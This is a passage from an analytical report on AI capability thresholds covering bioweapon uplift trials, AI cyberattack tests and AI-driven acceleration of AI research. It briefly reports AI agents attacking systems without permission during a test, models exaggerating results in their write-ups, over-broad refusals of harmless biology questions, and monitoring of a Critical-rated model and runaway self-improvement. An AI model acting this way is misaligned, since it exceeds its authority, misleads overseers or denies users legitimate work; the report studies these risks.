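A model also changes the outcome only for people who could do the practical work but couldn't find out what to do without it. If most of the people careful and patient enough to finish could manage with search engines and videos, few were left for the model to help. A written test only requires finding the answer, so a model can help anyone who lacks the knowledge.

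### The sceptics' case

The trial supports the sceptics' main argument, that lack of knowledge was never the chief obstacle. They say that hands-on skill, materials and intent matter more, and that the relevant information was already public.

The claim that models add little to public information was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Anthropic's planning trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues both gave the comparison group full use of the internet, and access to a model still made a large difference. According to Anthropic, this is because the internet is full of contradictory advice and people can't ask it questions when something goes wrong. However, a better plan doesn't show that someone could carry it out.

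About 94% of the novices in the trial failed to finish the core tasks, so hands-on skill is a real barrier. But some of it may be easier to acquire than sceptics assume. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult without a teacher, but more than half of the people without an AI model managed it. In a 2024 Anthropic pilot, eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures. Claude did not appear to help, but everyone did surprisingly well. If people can learn such skills from videos, the need for tacit knowledge offers less protection, and any information they still lack matters more.

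The trial could not test whether participants could obtain materials, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and everything in it. Participants also practised each task separately instead of completing one project from start to finish. A real attacker would face more obstacles than these novices did, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that information alone may not be enough to overcome them.

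Models may also make it easier to obtain the materials for a biological weapon. SecureBio tests whether models can devise ways around biosecurity screening, and in 2026 Astra gave the first answer to receive full marks. The reviewers doubted that Astra's plan would be efficient or reliable, so its practical value is uncertain.

Nobody outside government has good information about intent. Anthropic calls an AI-assisted biological attack a low-probability, high-impact risk and says that its own staff disagree about the size of it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They evidently expect other obstacles to limit the effect, but twice the risk of an epidemic would still be very serious.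 Their estimate should be treated with some caution, because experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that models would more than double the success rate in the 2025 trial, from 12% to 27%.

The sceptics have the stronger argument about novices using models from mid-2025. But models have improved a great deal since then, and a trial of beginners provides little evidence about the threshold for new weapons. Trained biologists already know how to work in a laboratory and can recognise a bad answer, so the obstacles that held back the novices would hinder them much less. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that calls the laboratory evidence mixed, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. That would help vaccine projects as well as weapons teams.

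### What restrictions cost medicine

Medical researchers need much of the same knowledge as weapons makers, so safeguards inevitably block some legitimate work. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Fable 5 handed the conversation to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, over a "sometimes comically" broad range of biological questions. When Anthropic introduced the level 3 safeguards, it acknowledged that they would sometimes affect harmless requests.

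Even if a filter is accurate, most of the questions it blocks will be harmless, because innocent people far outnumber attackers. Suppose ten out of a million biology questions come from would-be attackers. A filter that catches 95% of the attackers' questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop nine or ten dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance will be similar wherever attackers are rare.

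A mistake does almost no harm to a student who gets an answer from a slightly older model, but it could delay a team using the newest model to design a drug by weeks. Nobody has compared the total harm from these mistakes with the reduction in risk, and there is little evidence on either. A narrow filter is easier to justify than a broad one, since most biology questions have nothing to do with weapons.

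Safeguards for the expert threshold are likely to disrupt legitimate research more than those for the novice threshold. A novice seeking help with a known weapon has to ask about that weapon, whereas an expert working on a new one may ask questions that look like ordinary research. If a model crosses the expert threshold, Anthropic's policy is to extend its protections to more uses. The company already exempts some trusted users from its classifiers, which lets an established laboratory keep working, but a small research group without the right connections may find it harder to qualify.

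## Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are the kind of misuse with the most evidence. Researchers can have a model attack a simulated company network as many times as they like, whereas they can't let volunteers build a biological weapon. Criminals and spies also attack real networks every day, so researchers can compare test results with a record of actual harm. OpenAI has already declared that several of its models are at the highest level in its framework.

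### How companies define the threshold

The definitions use a few terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody make software do what its owner doesn't want, and an exploit is a way of using such a flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists yet. A hardened system is one its owner has made difficult to attack.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, collected the companies' definitions. The table paraphrases several of them.

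| Company | What a model must do to cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Remove existing obstacles to attacking on a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice |
| OpenAI: Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal |
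| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Meta | Bring about one of three outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network, either quickly or for much less than criminals charge |
| Magic, a small developer | Meet one of several tests, such as cutting an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days at least tenfold |
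| Anthropic | No threshold |

OpenAI's High level mainly concerns the number of attacks, while its Critical level mainly concerns the kind of attack. A model that let criminals run thousands of ordinary break-ins could be rated High even if it couldn't invent new kinds of attack. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have no equivalent of Critical. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy listed zero-day exploits, complex malware and hard-to-detect intrusions as possible serious risks.

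### The network tests of 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to work through without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI built in a route through it and estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

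Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, although its policy no longer had a cyber category that could have required the restriction.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish the range, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts. It also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done, in three of ten attempts (both results are from Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*). AISI thought that such skills were increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer can't avoid them just by not training a model for hacking.

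AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or a little under threefold growth a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Newer models then surpassed the projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

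AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. This time AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had broken into the network in every run they completed. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

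| Model | Released in 2026 | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of reliability, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of such a streak. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, since AISI thinks more time or different instructions might have helped it.

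The low cost of an attempt may matter more than its reliability. If an attempt on a real company cost $168 and worked 1% of the time (a hypothetical rate), a successful break-in would cost about $17,000 on average, which a criminal could easily recover from one ransom.

The models also formed hypotheses about the network, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI had expected the range to last much longer.

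### What the tests leave open

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, among other conditions that helped them. Doing so is the right way to measure ability, but the results are weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

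Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders, so the test can't show whether a team would have noticed the models. An attack that takes 15 hours gives an alert team plenty of time to respond.

A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started with a foothold in the network. In the next version, AISI plans to test separately how models perform when they start outside the network and when they start with a foothold.

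Other conditions made the task harder or had mixed effects. The models had no internet access, and the simulation had no employees for them to deceive. The network was smaller than most companies' networks, so there was less to search but also fewer ways in.

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, in particular the part of the definition about carrying out a new attack from start to finish. The results do support it, but such an attack normally starts with getting into the network, and the setup error spared the models some of that work.

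OpenAI needed to satisfy only one of the definition's two parts, and its evidence mostly concerns the other. It had experts direct Astra to attack a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, the model found unknown vulnerabilities and combined them into an attack triggered by opening a file. In the operating system, it gave an ordinary user account full control. These were real products, but the definition refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to generalise from a few.

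Results were more mixed in an outside test on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the challenges labelled Easy and 39% of those labelled Hard, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any labelled Elite, the most difficult group. The labels are at best a rough guide to difficulty, because Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones.

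The Critical rating still looks reasonable, because substantial evidence supports both parts of the definition. Nobody has published a test of these models against a large network with alert defenders.

### Did the ability become harm?

Criminals and governments were using AI in cyberattacks well before any model reached the Critical threshold. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month in 2025. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had run a spying campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

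For most of 2026, such cases didn't lead to a visible rise in attacks. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of newly found flaws.

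Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers ran security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they used was new, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities.

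These attacks are closer to the danger described in OpenAI's High level than in its Critical level. The strictest safeguards on the newest models would have done little to prevent them, because many of the attackers didn't need those models. Developers also can't withdraw an open model after people have downloaded it.

The phrase "a marked rise" doesn't specify how many attacks there were or how much damage they did. But organisations in several sectors had reported incidents to the NCSC, so AI was probably already increasing the number of successful attacks by late 2026. There is much less public evidence of attackers using the rarer abilities that made Astra Critical.

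### Finding flaws and fixing them

A model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders, who have some advantages. A software maker has the source code and can search it before selling the product, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. When AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of its own research platform, it found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Horne said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

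Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers gain more from AI for now because defenders can't use it as freely. For example, a criminal may not care if their AI agent crashes a hospital's computers, but the hospital could put patients at risk if it let its own agent install a faulty update. Hospital staff have to test the update, find a safe time to install it and get approval.

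Flaws can therefore be found faster than they are fixed, especially when volunteers maintain the software and have to check every report themselves. Horne said that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, but each customer still has to decide when to install it.

A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Astra's perfect score on writing attacks for known flaws is worrying because someone with a similar model could study the fix and attack people who haven't installed it yet.

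Developers can help defenders by giving them access first, but the head start may be short. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI found that the best open models were about four months behind leading closed models on some cyber tests and about seven months behind on The Last Ones. If the same gaps applied to GPT-6 Astra, open models would match it between January and April 2027. The gap could be longer for harder attacks, such as Zero Energy, on which AISI had not yet tested open models.

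In the next year or two, AI seems likely to help attackers more than defenders, because attackers can use a newly found flaw immediately and defenders usually can't fix one that fast. AI could eventually help defenders more if software makers use it to remove most flaws before release, though old equipment that nobody updates would remain exposed.

The balance between attack and defence affects governments as well as criminals. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) predicts that AI agents able to run whole cyber operations will intensify competition between states, because attacks will require less labour and some damaging ones will become easier to carry out.

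### A threshold built from linked estimates

A capability threshold depends only on what the model can do, so it is hard to combine with all this evidence. Jackson and colleagues argue that many cyber thresholds rely on ability tests or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence about real attacks. In January 2026, they proposed building risk thresholds with Bayesian networks.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows from each fact to the ones it influences. For every fact, the analyst states how likely it is under each combination of the facts that point to it. New evidence about one fact can then change the estimates for the facts connected to it.

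Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or access. Here is a much simpler version. **All the numbers are invented.** An analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that a new model can write convincing messages tailored to each employee of a company. The model then takes a test that 90% of capable models pass, along with 20% of incapable ones. If it passes, the probability that it is capable becomes:

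*(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 75%*

The probability that the model is capable can be used to estimate the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose a phishing campaign gets into a company 30% of the time with a capable model and 10% of the time with an incapable one. Before the test, the probability that the model was capable was 40%, so the campaign's chance of getting in was 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10%, or 18%. The test raised that probability to 75%, so the chance is now 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10%, or 25%. If one break-in in five causes a serious loss, a campaign's chance of causing one has risen from 3.6% to 5%.

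| Estimate | Before the test | After the model passes | After companies also improve their filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can write convincing tailored messages | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| A campaign gets into the company | 18% | 25% | 17.5% |
| A campaign causes a serious loss | 3.6% | 5% | 3.5% |

In the last column, better email filters have reduced a capable model's success rate from 30% to 20%. If a regulator had set the limit at 4%, the model would have crossed it after the test and dropped back below it once companies improved their defences, without any change in the model.

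The method makes an analyst's assumptions visible and can represent factors that depend on each other, which simpler risk models often treat as independent. But someone still has to supply every probability and decide which arrows to draw, so an exact-looking answer can rest on poor guesses.

Phishing is also relatively easy to model because analysts can learn from so many past attacks. The Critical level concerns unprecedented attacks, for which analysts would have little but expert opinion. Bayesian networks therefore seem better suited to the many ordinary attacks that the NCSC described. Jackson and colleagues offer a method and don't propose a particular limit.

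### After a model reached the top level

When OpenAI decided in August that Astra might be Critical, it had to guard against outsiders misusing the model and against the model attacking something without permission, as other OpenAI agents had recently done during a test.

OpenAI isolated the computers that ran Astra more strictly from the internet and from its other networks. It also set up detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks. When a likely violation of an important security boundary triggers an alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

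OpenAI initially limited customers' access to advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that look risky get more refusals. The company warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical, the top level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The possibility that it had reached that level led to a delay of weeks and restrictions on one kind of use.

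OpenAI's framework described the danger early but left the necessary safeguards for later. Its first version, in December 2023, already had a Critical level for cyberattacks, more than two years before the company had such a model. The current definition was also clear enough for AISI to compare its own results with it. But before August, OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover every training run in which a model could use tools. On 18 August, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

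Other frameworks offered less guidance. Anthropic had no cyber threshold to guide its decision on how to release Mythos Preview, and the US government didn't rely on a company threshold when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two later models in June.

OpenAI's scale also has no level above Critical, the rating it gave both GPT-6.2 models in November. Breaking into Zero Energy cost about two-fifths as much with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-6 Astra, yet both models are rated Critical. Thesis9 reports that AISI sees no sign of progress slowing. If every leading model is soon Critical, the rating won't help OpenAI decide when a further improvement calls for stronger safeguards.

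## AI that does AI research

AI now does a growing share of AI research, and faster research would make models better at hacking, biology and everything else sooner. Companies therefore set thresholds for the ability to do AI research. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build safeguards against a dangerous capability that is 18 months away at the usual rate of progress. If research doubles in speed, the capability arrives in nine months, three months before the safeguards are ready.

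The company could also use AI to build the safeguards faster, but some safety work can't be hurried. For example, using more AI agents to analyse the results wouldn't shorten an eight-week laboratory trial.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI systems, which do the same in turn. Amodei (September 2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this was starting to happen across the industry, that it was the main reason AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, and that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. The process can begin with models that are merely useful to researchers, whereas Good's "intelligence explosion" began with a machine better than people at everything.

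### How companies define the threshold

Some definitions concern how fast AI is improving, and others concern whether a model could replace researchers.

| Company | Faster progress | Replacing researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | AI progress doubles, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase | A model could stand in for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost |
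| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Critical can also mean an agent that is better than human research scientists |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | A model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

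Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company compares the current rate of progress with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI helped much. A doubling that comes only from more staff or more chips doesn't count, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Expecting a doubling also meets the threshold, even if Anthropic hasn't observed one.

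That last rule matters because test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. OpenAI's fivefold measure has this problem. If progress ran at five times the 2024 rate for four months before OpenAI was sure of it, the company would already have made 20 months of progress at the 2024 rate. OpenAI's alternative test, an agent better than human scientists, could give an earlier warning.

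### When progress feeds on itself

Whether self-improvement would accelerate or fade depends mainly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In a simple model, AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. If software efficiency, the amount of useful work done per chip, doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Those researchers find further improvements, but the easy ones are gone, so each doubling takes more work than the last.

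The important number is how many times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Call it the return on research.

If the return is 2, total research must grow by a factor of 1.41, the square root of 2, to double efficiency once. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers are doing the work, so it takes only 1.41 ÷ 2, or 71%, as long.

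If the return is 0.5, total research has to quadruple for each doubling of efficiency. Each doubling then takes four times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes twice as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months in both cases.

| Doubling of efficiency | Return of 2 | Return of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 24 months |
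| Third | 6 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 96 months |
| All four | 31 months | 15 years |

With a return of exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months. Above 1, progress accelerates, and below 1 it slows down. In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. That is impossible, so something outside the model must eventually stop the process. It matters in practice whether this happens before or after AI becomes dangerous.

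The historical record doesn't settle which case is closer to reality. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. Calculating the return also requires knowing how fast research input grew. If input means people, and the total work they did doubled every 16 months (an invented rate), the return is 2. If input means computing power for experiments, and that doubled every six months, as training compute roughly does, the return is 0.75. The same record can therefore imply acceleration or decline, depending on how much experiments matter.

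### Thorstad's objections and the shortage of compute

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that nobody has produced strong enough evidence for a claim as large as runaway self-improvement. One of his objections is that good ideas become harder to find. For example, Bloom and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) found that keeping chip density doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

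The growth model already allows for this, and the chip figures support acceleration. Density doubled about 20 times over the period, while research effort grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. This implies a return of about 5 doublings of density per doubling of research effort. However, chipmakers also spent more and more on factories, so research did not produce all of the gain, and AI software may behave differently.

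Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in computer chess. But whether gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them. On the usual chess rating scale, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a program whose rating climbs steadily soon becomes unbeatable for humans.

Physical limits are a stronger objection to a singularity than to the thresholds. Chips, energy and money are finite, and the scope for better software presumably is too. But Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubled rate of progress, and a few further doublings of efficiency could bring dangerous abilities forward by years.

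Thorstad's remaining major objection is that progress depends on whatever is hardest to speed up. In AI research, that may be compute, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Suppose AI labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that research output is the square root of their product. With a fixed number of chips, twice as many AI researchers would produce only 1.41 times as much research. In the case with a return of 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last, so every doubling would now take 12 months. Progress would accelerate only if the return exceeded 2.

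One reply is that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a given model, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that kind. Both inputs then double together, and a return above 1 is enough again. This argument works for small experiments, but less well for ideas that researchers can test only on the largest models, because companies tend to make those models as big as their chips allow.

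*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic removed the analysis from the public report, so outsiders can't examine it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

That report is the most thorough measurement so far. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. They took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

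The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions varies give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise.

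METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, that would mean AI had added 80% of the old rate and other factors 20%. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. The research group Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of AI capability it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

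METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't check most of the case for METR's overall conclusions. METR could publish those conclusions and describe the missing evidence, which included forecasts of how future models would score. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up.

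The reason for withholding the full report is plausible, because a published recipe for faster research could make the problem worse. But the public then has to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR itself says had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic could show the full report to a government without giving it to competitors, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand to see it.

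### How Anthropic came to meet its own threshold

Anthropic's statements changed quickly. In February, it relied partly on a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. A May review by METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

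In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the report, Anthropic was less certain and said the factor might be higher than two. METR calculated that one set of numbers in that version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

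On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said that it didn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerned a trend rather than a single model. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

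Anthropic's policy for this situation is to record all critical work on AI development and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. The company also plans more security research and more systematic tests of whether its models are aligned. The policy doesn't require it to stop or slow its research.

### Twelve times faster, or twice?

In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, a far larger effect than METR's factor of two. METR treated this as very loose evidence because staff voted with emoji on a messaging service.

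Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the two figures could still be consistent. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve because developers use more training compute and because they find better methods, and AI systems that do research speed up only the second. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one unit, better methods must contribute three to double the total from two to four, so they have to improve three times as fast.

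Methods come from researchers' work and from experiments. If these matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't grow any faster, researchers have to work nine times as fast to triple the output of methods. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times. Some months of faster progress also use up easy ideas, which raises the estimate to perhaps ten times.

By the same arithmetic, quadrupling the normal rate of progress would require methods to contribute seven units and researchers to work 49 times as fast. AI labour might well grow that much, because companies can run more copies of a model and each new model is better. But a tenfold speedup for researchers doesn't mean that progress will soon be ten times as fast.

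Cotra's estimate and the poll are both too rough for their agreement to be strong evidence. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had judged even a fourfold gain very unlikely. By its definition, AI's help would have to be worth as much as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Counting output doesn't give a reliable estimate either. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that code per engineer had risen to eight times its former level, but warned that this overstated the gain in productivity.

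### Fast research, poor inventions

In other tests, AI looks much less capable as a researcher. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported an experiment in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models exaggerated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the problem, and they already knew of the method, so they weren't really inventing it.

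According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), agents working without help in October completed an estimated 46% of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

These results can all be true, because inventing a method takes up only a small part of research time. A person can have an idea in an afternoon and spend a week testing it. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Suppose a team tests ten ideas a month and one works. If agents do the coding and the team can test 30 ideas of the same quality, it will find three that work, even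 though the agents contributed no ideas.

A company can meet Anthropic's threshold for faster progress while its models are far from replacing its scientists. Epoch AI's result is evidence about how close models are to replacing scientists, although it covers one method and two models that are no longer the newest. OpenAI's result is closer to measuring faster progress, but it depends on which tasks its researchers choose to give agents. The success rate will rise without any improvement in the models if researchers learn to assign only suitable work, and it will understate improvement if they assign harder work as their trust grows.

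Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, covered in the section on that measure, is another sign of acceleration.

In September, Anthropic proposed a more direct approach in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that the concern is a shift from AI that collaborates with people to AI that leads, for example by choosing the direction of research. Outsiders can check a company's use of compute more easily than most other things about it, so that measure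 may be the most useful one if companies ever agree to slow down. The share of research done by AI is the measure closest to the threshold. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from it and expects Anthropic's AI to lead the company's research by mid-2027.

### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has reached a similar view. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, all the authors forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Before the update, the author who expected it soonest gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

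The forecast's main new evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, so the forecast is not independent support for METR's finding. If the true speedup is a factor closer to 1.3 than to 2, much of the reason for changing the forecast disappears. The forecast also depends on the acceleration continuing until models can do what Epoch AI's two models could not.

But some recent forecasts have been too low. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who studies AI timelines, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. A forecast that moves by more than a year because of one report is uncertain, but that uncertainty is a poor reason to assume there is plenty of time.

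### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a rule aimed at the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. He places self-improvement on a spectrum. At one end are uses that have been routine for years, such as having a model write code to filter data. At the other end, AI builds its successor, which builds the next, and no human intervenes or understands what is happening. AI can't do this yet, but Amodei thinks it may be able to soon and that no company should let it.

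Amodei suggests a legally required waiting period to separate the two. A company that trains a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The section on proposals to stop or slow at a set point covers the wider case for slowing down.

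Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between the two figures to the pressure on AI companies to keep pace with rivals and satisfy investors. Amodei said the wait might get longer. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

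The 14-day wait drew immediate criticism. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that runaway self-improvement would put AI beyond anyone's control after six generations of models. Waiting 14 days at each generation would gain only 84 days, even if all research stopped during the waits. Häggström thinks a company on course for such a disaster should stop, whatever its competitors do.

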